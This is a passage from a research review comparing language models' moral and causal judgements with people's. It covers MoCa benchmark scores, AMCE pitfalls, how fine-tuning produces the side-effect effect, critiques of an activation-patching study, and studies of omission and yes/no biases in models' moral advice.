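| Davinci-003 | 41.3% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.39 |
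| GPT-4 | 43.1% | 0.61 | 0.44 | 1.89 |

Each of these models except davinci-002 is the best on at least one measure. Alpaca has the lowest error and cross-entropy of all the models tested, although its AUC shows that it can barely tell a "yes" story from a "no" story. Like GPT-4, it gave written answers, so a likely explanation is that it often replied "not sure".

Using several measures can also show why a score changed. OpenAI made davinci-003 by training davinci-002 further on people's preferences. On the moral stories, the three-way score fell from 32.3% to 20.2% and cross-entropy rose from 0.74 to 2.61, but AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.61. The newer model ordered the stories nearly as well but was much more confident, which would have reduced its matches with people's answers on the many ambiguous stories.

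### Searching for a better prompt

Nie and colleagues tried to raise agreement by giving both versions of GPT-3.5 one-line personas, such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist". They tested 25 of these. On the moral stories, davinci-002 scored 32.3% without a persona and 28.9% on average with one. Its score was 37.1% with the best persona and 18.5% with the worst. Personas affected causal judgements much less, with davinci-003's scores ranging from 37.2% to 42.7%.

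The best persona for the moral stories was "Allen Lee is a really cool guy". There is no obvious reason this would make a model's moral judgements more typical, so luck is a better explanation. With 62 stories, a score of about 29% has a standard error of nearly six points, so the best of 25 equally good personas could easily score eight points above the average.

When the researchers had a program search for prompts, they guarded against this kind of luck by setting aside five stories from each set as examples. They had a language model write 200 descriptions of someone called James who had answered as people did, and picked the description that best predicted those answers. For davinci-002 on the moral stories, the chosen description was "James is a consequentialist", meaning someone who judges actions by their results. It raised the three-way score to 40.4%.

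However, AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.46, so the model no longer gave higher probabilities to actions that most people found permissible than to ones they did not. Nearly half of the moral stories are ambiguous, so the gain probably came from moving more answers towards the middle. Even then, the score was below the 46.8% that a model would get by answering "ambiguous" every time. Nie and colleagues also warn against concluding that people are consequentialists. In one story, killing five children in an orphanage would save hundreds of others, and participants overwhelmingly rejected the killing. On the causal stories, the search produced prompts such as "good student" and "trustworthy source", which made almost no difference.

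### Which features of a story matter

An overall score doesn't show what a model responds to. For that, Nie and colleagues used the average marginal component effect (AMCE), a measure from survey research. It compares all the stories that have a feature with all those that have its alternative:

AMCE = (sum of Y over stories with the feature) / n₁ − (sum of Y over stories with the alternative) / n₀

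Y is the share of people who said yes to a story, or the model's probability of "yes", and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of stories of each kind.

In an invented example, the event breaks a norm in two of four causal stories. The shares of people who say yes are 0.8 and 0.7 for those two stories and 0.5 and 0.4 for the others, so the AMCE of breaking a norm is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. A model's probabilities of answering yes are 0.9 and 0.9 for the first two and 0.9 and 0.7 for the others, so its AMCE is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The model's probabilities are higher overall than the human shares, but breaking a norm raises them only a third as much.

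In the real data, an abnormal event raised people's chance of answering "yes" by about 25 percentage points. The table compares the models with people on this feature and five others.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal event, not a normal one | More often a cause | Davinci-003 had a stronger tendency than people. Alpaca and two small GPT-3 models had none. |
| Prescriptive norm, not a statistical one | More often a cause | GPT-4, Claude v1 and davinci-002 were similar to people. Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo leaned the other way. |
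| Harm as a side effect, not a means | More permissible | No model had a clear preference. |
| The agent benefits, not only others | More permissible | Claude v1 agreed. Davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 leaned the other way. |
| Impersonal force, not personal | More permissible | Only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 agreed. |
| Inevitable harm, not avoidable | Often less bad | GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude v1 reacted much more strongly than other models. |

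Models with similar overall scores could differ from people in different ways. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 40.3% on the moral stories and GPT-4 scored 41.9%. On the causal stories, GPT-4 gave more weight to prescriptive norms, as people did, while GPT-3.5-turbo gave more weight to statistical norms.

A model's AMCE can differ from people's because the model misreads the story, fails to recognise the feature, or recognises it but gives it a different weight. To look for misreading, Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain some of their answers that differed from people's. GPT-4 got the facts right in all 20 of its explanations, while one of the small GPT-3 models got them wrong in 11 of 20. To test recognition, they showed davinci-002 the relevant passage of each story and asked which version of the feature it contained. The model was right 80% of the time about whether an event was normal,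 compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. It was right only 58% of the time about whether a harm was a means or a side effect, compared with 62.5% for always giving the more common answer. At least for that model, the missing preference for side effects may reflect a failure to distinguish them from means.

### How an average over stories can mislead

An AMCE averages a factor's effect over everything else that varies in the stories, so it can hide an effect that changes direction from one kind of story to another. In the experiments by Icard and colleagues, breaking a prescriptive rule raised people's causal ratings by 2.24 points when the outcome needed both events and lowered them by 0.93 when either one was enough. In a set with equal numbers of both kinds of story, the average effect would be about 0.65. A model that added 0.65 to its rating of every rule-breaker would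 match that average but get the effect wrong in both kinds.

A more serious problem arises when two features tend to occur together. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing the person uses personal force and makes the death a means of stopping the trolley. When someone pulls a lever instead, the force is impersonal and the death is a side effect. Suppose most of the stories in a set of ten follow one of these two patterns, and that people's judgments depend only on whether the harm is a means, while the model's depend only on personal force.

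| Kind of story | Number | People who say "permissible" | Model's probability of "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means, personal force | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Means, impersonal force | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Side effect, personal force | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Side effect, impersonal force | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The AMCE of a side effect is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for people and 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 for the model, although the model ignores this feature completely. The AMCEs of impersonal force are reversed, at 0.30 for people and 0.50 for the model. People and the model base their answers on entirely different features, and they agree on eight of the ten stories only because the features coincide. A reader who saw only the AMCEs would wrongly conclude that both care about both features and weigh them a little differently.

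The difference appears only in the two uncommon kinds of story. A tester can find it by comparing stories that share every other marked feature, or by fitting a regression that includes both features. Either method needs enough of the uncommon stories, so it is better to write the set from templates, with every combination of features appearing equally often.

AMCE is unbiased if features are assigned to stories at random, as they are when a computer generates the stories. Nie and colleagues argue that stories drawn from many papers with different aims come close to random assignment. But they acknowledge that their selection may have biased the estimates, and the moral stories come from only four papers. Their choice of causal pairs adds another bias. They looked for changes that had already significantly changed people's judgments, so the set has few stories in which a change affects a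 model's judgments but not people's.

### Newer models on related sets

No one seems to have published results for 2026 models on the full MoCa set. The nearest substitutes are general benchmarks that include many of the same stories. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, has 187 stories of this kind, 141 with questions about causation and 46 with questions about intention. Its labels are only "yes" and "no", so a story on which people split 51 to 49 counts the same as one on which they all agreed.

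*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, most of them from 2024, on these stories. GPT-4o scored 62.4%, and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest score, 69.2%. Every model did better on intention than on causation. GPT-4o scored 85.2% on intention and 54.9% on causation, so a single figure for both would be misleading.

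The best models scored about as well as the average person on this task, who scored 69.6%. That average is low because individuals often disagree with the majority, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A model that always predicted the majority's answer would score 100%, as the best person did. The fair comparison is with the majority answer of a second group of people, which should match the labels much more often than one person does.

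Zhang and colleagues raised the scores by dividing the work between the model and a set of rules. The model lists the events in the story and notes whether each was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, broke a norm or was intended. The rules, which come from psychological research, turn these notes into a "yes" or "no". This raised GPT-4's score from 66.8% to 75.5%, which suggests that models disagree with people partly because they weigh features differently. However, a combined system can match people because researchers supplied the weights.

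Zhang and colleagues then built a larger set of 1,093 stories, 930 of which GPT-4o wrote by moving existing stories to new settings. On this set, two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored 57.1% and 55.0%, little more than the 53.8% that answering "yes" every time would score. The models without reasoning scored between 58.7% and 64.9%. With the rules, DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.7%.

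That gain is weaker evidence than the gain on the original stories. The rewritten stories kept the old labels, and no large group of people judged the new versions. The researchers also checked that their own rules produced those labels, which biases the set in favour of the rules. When four people judged 100 of the stories, they matched the labels only 66% of the time on average.

The causal task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) mixes stories from MoCa with questions about necessary and sufficient causes. Random answers score 38%. GPT-4o scored 54.0%, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 54.5% and 54.0%. On a multi-step arithmetic task, by contrast, o3-mini scored 73.0% and GPT-4o scored 5.5%. Longer reasoning helps when there is a correct answer to work out, but it may help less when the answer depends on what most people said, especially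 if the labels are noisy.

Kazemi and colleagues also break down Gemini 2.0 Flash's results by type of story, showing differences that a single three-way score can conceal. The model matched people on 45% of 142 causal stories, close to GPT-4's score in 2023. It was right on 38 of the 48 "yes" stories, 25 of the 49 "no" stories and 1 of the 45 ambiguous ones, so it scored 65% on the stories with a clear majority. It called too many things causes and almost never identified the stories on which people were divided.

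The most recent comparison, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, instead asked people and models to estimate how probable causes and effects were in short descriptions. Asking the models that agreed less with people to reason step by step brought their answers closer to people's, with rank correlations of up to about 0.85. Yet most models still differed from people in a consistent way. If either of two causes could explain an effect, learning that one was present should make the other less likely. The models made this adjustment strongly, while people made it only weakly. The models arguably reasoned better here, but this difference would lower any score for agreement with people.

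## Finding out what training contributes

A model that calls the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional may have learned this asymmetry from the text it was first trained on, or from the later training that made it a chatbot. Researchers can try to find out which by giving the same stories to a base model and its fine-tuned version. Both share the same architecture and initial training, so any consistent difference in their answers comes from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also teaches a model to answer questions at all, so different answers don't necessarily mean that the model judges the stories differently.

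### The side-effect effect before and after fine-tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), makes this comparison using the 80 side-effect stories by Ngo and colleagues. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and does not care at all how it affects them. The researchers asked whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths, requested a number from 0 to 10, and ended the prompt with "Answer:". They tested both versions of six models from 2023 and 2024, and took 283 runs from each. The table gives the average ratings.

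| Model | Base: harm | Base: help | Base: gap | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Fine-tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
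| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

Every base model had a gap of about half a point or less, and every fine-tuned model had a gap of at least 1.6 points. People had a gap of 3.15 points (7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help) in the small study that the researchers used for comparison. The gaps in Ngo and colleagues' first experiment and the Italian study were about 2.0 and 3.4 points when their ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Compared with any of these baselines, the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models had a smaller gap than people, and Gemma-2-27B had a much larger one.

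Fine-tuning also raised the models' ratings of intentionality in general. Mistral's ratings rose by 4.45 points for harmful side effects and by 2.84 for helpful ones. After fine-tuning, Mistral, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B all rated helpful side effects above 6, on the intentional side of the scale, while people's average rating was slightly below the midpoint.

Raimondi and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb moral concepts more fully and so show a stronger effect. The three Gemma models fit this, but the two Llama models, which come from different releases, do not. Even within Gemma, the 27B model had a larger gap between its harm and help ratings than the 9B model because it rated help more than two points lower, not because it rated harm higher.

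### Whether the base models were answering

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning creates the effect, but a base model might have the asymmetry and be unable to show it in this format. The base models' averages all lie between 3.5 and 5.6, about what we would expect if the models were producing numbers without much regard to the story.

Suppose that a share λ of a model's ratings is random, with an average of m, and that the rest reflect a judgement of the story, with an average of M. Then

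average rating = λm + (1 − λ)M

measured gap = (1 − λ)(M for harm − M for help)

Random answers shrink the gap between the harm and help ratings without changing its direction. If the base version of Llama-3.1-8B judged the stories exactly as the fine-tuned version does, but 85% of its ratings were random with an average of 5, its averages would be 5.47 for harm and 5.23 for help. Its actual averages were 5.59 and 5.35. For Mistral, 96% of the ratings would have to be random and average about 3.4, which is possible if its random answers skew towards low digits. The ratings therefore can't rule out that the base models share the fine-tuned models' judgements, but this arithmetic doesn't show that they do.

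The spread of the ratings also suggests that the base versions answered largely at random. The average of 40 numbers drawn at random from 0 to 10 has a standard deviation of 0.50. In the three models of the main study, the base versions' averages over 40 stories had standard deviations of 0.59 to 0.62 across runs. If the ratings within a run are independent, a model's ratings of any one story typically varied at least as much as random numbers would. The answers were not entirely random, though, since Gemma-2-9B's gap of 0.51 is about ten times what random variation between runs would typically produce.

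Base models give similar answers to questions unrelated to morality. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put survey questions to base models of various sizes. The larger models often spread their answers almost evenly over the options, regardless of how Americans had answered, so a researcher using those answers to study the models' opinions would not find any.

Children may fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't hold all of it in memory. Psychologists call such obstacles task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same problem in language models. For example, they asked models which of two sentences was more grammatical, "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability,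 without asking it a question. Models did better on the second test, and the difference was largest in models with fewer parameters or less training. None of the tasks involved moral judgement, but a rating from 0 to 10 makes similar demands, because a model has to treat the text as a question, understand the scale and turn a judgement into a number.

### Controls for the base model

The simplest control is a set of four stories with obvious answers. In the first, a woman waters her neighbour's roses because she wants them to thrive. In the second, she pours weedkiller on them because she wants them dead. In the other two, a pipe she didn't know about bursts under her garden, reviving the roses in the third story and drowning them in the fourth. The woman plainly intends the results in the first two stories but not in the last two, and each pair has one good result and one bad one.

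If a base model rates the deliberate acts near 9 and the accidents near 1, it can use the scale, and a small gap on the side-effect stories means that it lacks the effect. If it rates all four stories near 5, a small gap doesn't show whether it has the effect. For cases in between, a tester can divide the side-effect gap by the gap between the deliberate acts and the accidents. If this second gap were 1 point for the base version of Llama and 7 for the fine-tuned version (both invented numbers), the real side-effect gaps of 0.24 and 1.60 would give ratios of 0.24 and 0.23. Fine-tuning would then have made the model better at expressing its judgements without changing how much the side effect influenced them.

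Another control is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt begins with a few worked examples. These could be the rose stories, with ratings of 10, 10, 0 and 0 filled in, as long as the tester uses different stories to check that the model is using the scale. The examples must include both intentional and unintentional results, with good and bad cases of each. If the prompt contained only the stories about the weedkiller and the revived roses, the model would learn from it that bad results are intentional and good ones are not, which is the effect under test.

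Reading the token probability of each digit removes the random variation between runs, but a model that spreads its probability evenly over the scale will still average about 5. It makes more sense to drop the scale, continue the prompt after the story with "Bill did this", and compare the probabilities of "on purpose" and "by accident". This is much closer to what a base model learned to do. However, in ordinary text people may discuss intentions more often after something bad has happened, so the tester should repeat the measurement with versions in which Bill doesn't know about the side effect. If the gap between harm and help is just as large there, it comes from word associations and not from a judgement about what he foresaw.

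The most thorough and most expensive control would be to fine-tune the base model on 0-to-10 ratings unrelated to conduct, such as how heavy objects are or how warm cities are. This would teach the model the format without teaching it anything about intentions. If the model then showed the side-effect effect, the effect must already have been present after the first stage of training. Raimondi and colleagues report none of these controls, so their comparison shows that the effect appears in the answers after fine-tuning but doesn't show that fine-tuning created it.

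### Replacing a model's internal state

The researchers also looked inside the three models of the main study. A language model of this kind processes text through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. This running list is called the residual stream. If hₗ is the list after layer l, and fₗ is what that layer computes, then

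hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

The last list determines the probabilities of the next token.

Raimondi and colleagues first averaged these lists over the 40 harm stories and over the 40 help stories, and measured how far the two averages differed at each layer. The differences were small at every layer in the base models and larger in the fine-tuned models, especially in the middle and later layers. This fits the view that fine-tuning created the effect, but the harm and help stories have different words and events, so the measure also picks up differences unrelated to intention. A base model would also show only small differences here if it wasn't working out an answer.

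A difference inside a model might also have no influence on its answer. To test for that influence, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces a model's internal state at one layer and records how the answer changes. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a layer, l.
2. Run a story through the base model and save its state after that layer.
3. Give the same story to the fine-tuned model, but replace its state after layer l with the saved one.
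4. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the calculation, and record the rating.
5. Do this for all 80 stories, then subtract the average rating for help from the average for harm.
6. Repeat everything for each of the other layers.

The replacement works because both versions have the same number of layers and the same list length, and they divide text into tokens in the same way. It isn't permanent, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

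At the best layer for each model, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the effect is located in a small set of layers and that a targeted change can remove it without retraining.

### Whether the effect has a location

The procedure replaces the work of every layer up to the point of insertion. Inserting the base model's state after layer 15, for example, discards everything that the fine-tuned model's first fifteen layers have computed. The result is a hybrid, with the base model's layers up to that point and the fine-tuned model's layers above it.

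Patching before the first layer would leave most or all of the fine-tuned model in place, and so most of the gap, while patching after the last layer would produce something very close to the base model, which has almost no gap. The gap therefore has to shrink somewhere in between, even if every layer contributes equally to the effect, so a small gap at one layer is poor evidence that the effect is located there. How the gap changes across all the layers is more informative. If it barely changes up to layer 14 and vanishes at layer 15, something important happens between them, whereas a steady decline would suggest that many layers contribute.

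A more precise test would replace only fₗ, a single layer's contribution to the fine-tuned model's state. The tester could also insert the fine-tuned model's state into the base model. If that produced the effect, the base model's later layers must already be able to turn such a state into a human-like pattern of ratings.

The gaps of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.03 are also the smallest the researchers found after trying every layer. With dozens of layers to choose from, some will come close to zero partly by luck. To avoid this, a tester could choose the layer using half the story pairs and measure the gap on the other half.

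More worryingly, the patched gaps are smaller than those of the base models, which were 0.24, 0.06 and 0.51. If patching only undid what fine-tuning had added, the gaps should have returned to those levels. The hybrid may instead have stopped distinguishing between the stories. A model that answers "7" to every story would have a gap of zero. Raimondi and colleagues report the gap after patching but not the average ratings behind it, which would help to show whether this happened. The rose stories would test it more directly, since a patch that removes only the side-effect effect should leave the model able to distinguish the weedkiller story from the burst-pipe story.

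To check whether patching had harmed the models' other abilities, the researchers tested them on four standard benchmarks. Compared with the fine-tuned models, the patched models' accuracy fell on average by 0.011 for Llama, 0.002 for Mistral and 0.015 for Gemma, which the researchers describe as minor losses. The table shows accuracy on two of the benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

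| Benchmark | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.644 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.593 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.697 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.451 | 0.541 | 0.534 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.426 | 0.559 | 0.461 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.454 | 0.602 | 0.554 |

Mistral's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.559 to 0.461, almost three-quarters of the way back to its base version's score. Its average hardly moved because its scores on MMLU and one other benchmark rose. On MMLU, all three models went at least 78% of the way back to their base scores, with Mistral rising and the other two falling. One would expect this from a hybrid whose lower layers have lost their fine-tuning, and it doesn't look like the removal of one moral bias. Llama is a partial exception because it kept nearly all its gain on TruthfulQA.

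### Other biases that appear with fine-tuning

Like the side-effect effect, some other human-like patterns are stronger in fine-tuned models. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested three biases found in human decision-making and reasoning. People prefer a sure prize to a risky one that is worth more on average (the certainty effect). They are more likely to accept an argument as valid if its conclusion is believable (belief bias). When choosing between two products, they are more likely to pick one of them if a third is added that is clearly worse than it (the decoy effect).

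The researchers scored each bias as how often a model chose a target option when the biasing feature was present, minus how often it did so when the feature was absent. A model that chose the target 90% of the time with the feature and 70% without it would score 0.20. The table gives scores for the certainty effect and for belief bias, which is scored separately for valid and invalid arguments.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
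|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The scores for the decoy effect were more mixed, and some were negative. The T5 and Mistral pairs are the clearest evidence, because their fine-tuning was only instruction training. OpenAI has not published exactly how davinci-002 differs from GPT-3. The researchers also could not compare GPT-4 with its base version, which OpenAI has never released.

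Itzhak and colleagues had the same trouble with base models. In early trials, the models kept producing questions instead of answers, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, corrected for how likely each was after the word "Answer:" alone. For the fine-tuned models, they took the answers from the generated text. Even with the correction, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time in the decoy experiment, whatever the products were. A model that does this can't show the bias, just as a model that guesses whether arguments are valid can't be influenced by their conclusions. Among the three GPT models, those that judged validity more accurately also showed more belief bias.

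Unlike Raimondi and colleagues, they tried few-shot prompting. Their examples, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, showed the format of the task without hinting at the answer. Most of the base models' scores stayed low, which suggests that fine-tuning did more than teach them the format. But Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct had scored without examples, so for Mistral a few examples produced as much bias as fine-tuning had. Because the study found both outcomes, we can't assume either one for the side-effect effect.

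Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two biases in chatbots' advice on moral dilemmas. The models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people do. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. To find the source of these biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the base model and Centaur did not, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

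Including Centaur makes this comparison more convincing than one between only a base model and a chatbot. Centaur was fine-tuned on people's answers in experiments, which gave it plenty of practice with such questions, so its lack of bias is harder to dismiss as a failure to follow the format. The bias therefore seems to come from something specific to chatbot training. The leaning towards "no" also shows that fine-tuning can make models less like people as well as more like them.

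### Pretraining and fine-tuning together

If fine-tuning fully explained a model's biases, two base models fine-tuned on the same instructions should end up with the same biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by training each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. The random order of the examples and the random starting values of some weights can also affect the result, so they trained every combination three times. They then scored the models on 32 biases.

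The two base models were a good choice because their original fine-tuning had moved their scores in opposite directions. For belief bias on valid arguments, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores on this bias and the certainty effect, and most versions of T5 still had positive ones, whichever instructions they had received.

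The researchers tested whether the models were more alike across all 32 biases when they shared a base model or instructions. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are closer to the rest of their own group than to the other group. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instructions 0.028 and at random 0.014. Models based on Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

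Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, and that fine-tuning brings them out. Their comparison favours the base model over the instructions as the main source of bias, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap a great deal. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text. To save money, the researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. This lighter training may leave more of the base model's tendencies intact, though the Llama 2 and Mistral models had been fully fine-tuned.

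This result is compatible with the low scores of base models in *Instructed to Bias*. A tendency can be absent from a base model's answers and still determine how fine-tuning changes the model. OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on belief bias before fine-tuning, but their scores then moved in opposite directions, and those directions mostly stayed the same when the instructions changed.

Nobody seems to have run such a swap for the side-effect effect, or to have repeated the comparison by Raimondi and colleagues on models from 2026. In their results, fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B had a gap more than twice as large as fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's. Each company used its own text and its own fine-tuning, so either could explain the difference. An obvious place to start would be to train both base models on the same instructions, several times each, and add the rose stories to check that the models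 can use the scale. The difference would come from the base models if Gemma's gap remained twice as large as Llama's, and from the fine-tuning if the gaps became equal.

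## What agreement with people says about alignment

If fine-tuning gives models the side-effect effect, it makes their judgements more like people's. That is an improvement only if models should share those judgements. Even then, a model that judges conduct as people do might not behave well itself.

### Whether a model should share the side-effect effect

The word "intentionally" seems to describe the chairman's state of mind, and his foresight and indifference are the same whether the program harms the environment or helps it. On this view, anyone who answers differently in the two cases has let the outcome affect their judgment of his state of mind. Nadelhoffer and Alicke both consider people's answers mistakes of roughly this kind, and if they are right, a model that reproduces the answers has learned the mistake. Developers could instead have models judge intent more objectively than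 people do, by applying the same test to the agent's state of mind whatever the outcome.

The proposal doesn't specify which test to apply. If acting intentionally requires aiming at the result, the chairman neither harmed nor helped the environment intentionally, and the model's answer will contradict the 82% of Knobe's participants who said he harmed it intentionally. If foresight is enough, he did both intentionally, and the model's answer will contradict the 77% who didn't say he helped it intentionally. Applying either test consistently therefore means contradicting a large majority about one of the two stories.

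Whether some words apply clearly depends on whether a result is good or bad. Nobody would say that a gardener ruined a lawn by making it greener, however much she changed it, and a model that applied "ruined" based on the amount of change alone would be misusing the word. On Knobe's view, "intentionally" works similarly, though less obviously.

A model that doesn't know this will misunderstand its users. Suppose a homeowner asks a model to read a builder's messages and alert her if he intentionally damages her trees. The builder writes that the trench will cut through the roots and that he doesn't care. A model that counts only what someone aims to do as intentional would report nothing, because the builder's aim is to dig the trench, and most homeowners would feel badly let down.

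Calling the side-effect effect an error requires a view of what "intentionally" ought to mean, because the effect is not a contradiction, which anyone would count as an error. The way nearly everyone uses the word is a strong starting point for that view. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use, and that their texts are increasingly part of how people pass on knowledge. A model that shares the effect may therefore help to entrench it, while one that lacks it could slowly change what the word means.

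### Predicting, advising and deciding

A model can predict how people use a word without following that usage in its own judgments, so the right behaviour depends on the task. A lawyer who wants to know how jurors will see a defendant needs a model that predicts their verdict, including their mistakes. For that purpose, a model is defective if it shows no side-effect effect or one twice as large as people's.

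An adviser has to understand a question as the person asking it does, but doesn't need to share every human leaning. In the *MoCa* stories, people were more willing to permit a harm if the person causing it also benefited, while several models were less willing. Someone who wants advice might well prefer the models' leaning. Users may also not notice such leanings. In *A moral Turing test*, an article on how people receive moral judgements written by models, participants often struggled to tell the models' justifications from human ones. They agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written, regardless of who wrote them.

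When a model makes the decision itself, the organisation using it should settle the standard beforehand. For example, a company might fine managers who intentionally raise its emissions and reward those who intentionally lower them. Two managers each choose a cheaper supplier, knowing how the choice will affect emissions but not caring. The first manager's choice raises emissions and the second's lowers them. A model that follows the human pattern would fine the first manager and give the second nothing. Some people would think this right, because managers deserve blame for a harm they ignore but no credit for a benefit they didn't care about. Others would call it unfair. The company can settle this itself by replacing "intentionally" in its rules with "knowing that it would" or "in order to".

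### Amplified biases in moral advice

The side-effect effect may or may not be an error, but a model that reverses its advice when only the wording changes is making one. Cheung and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in four studies. In the first, they gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and to 285 people from a representative American sample. The dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices at work. The collective action problems set self-interest against the good of a group, for example in deciding whether to save water during a drought.

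On the dilemmas, the models showed two biases, towards doing nothing and towards answering "no", which the researchers later traced to chatbot training. The models favoured inaction more than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. Wording affected people's answers somewhat, but it affected the models' answers much more. In the second study, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models still showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third study used everyday problems from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate, and again found both biases in the models but not in people.

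A tester has to ask each question both ways to tell these two biases apart. Suppose someone must either report her employer or keep quiet. Let y₁ be the share of runs in which a model answers "yes" to "Should I report it?", and y₂ the share in which it answers "yes" to "Should I keep quiet?". If the model is consistent, the two add up to 1. In general,

support for acting = (y₁ + 1 − y₂) / 2

leaning towards "no" = (1 − y₁ − y₂) / 2

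If y₁ is 0.30 and y₂ is 0.40, support for acting is 0.45 and the leaning towards "no" is 0.15. The first question alone shows 30% support for reporting, and three-quarters of the shortfall from an even split comes from the model's leaning towards the word "no". A tester who asked only that question would wrongly conclude that the model strongly prefers inaction.

The preference for inaction is harder to call an error, because many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. But Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so that view doesn't explain the result well.

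On the collective action problems, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did, such as donating money or helping a competitor. Many users would welcome this difference, though it would lower the models' score on any measure of agreement with people. Cheung and colleagues warn that the difference may come from training models to be helpful and harmless rather than from deeper moral reasoning.

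Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that developers can't detect such problems just by asking people to rate a model's answers. This is plausible, because a rater who sees one answer at a time can't tell that the model would give the opposite advice if the question were reworded. Maier also says it is still unclear how much biased advice changes people's decisions.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements cannot be maintained.

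Developers have since replaced the models that Cheung and colleagues tested, but researchers are still studying both biases. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides the yes–no bias into stance, position, word and verdict. The distinction is useful because a model might answer "no" because it favours the word, because of where the word appears among the options, or because it judges the act to be wrong. *OMIT the Action* (2026) aims to measure omission bias independently of how the question is framed.

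### Knowing what is right and doing it

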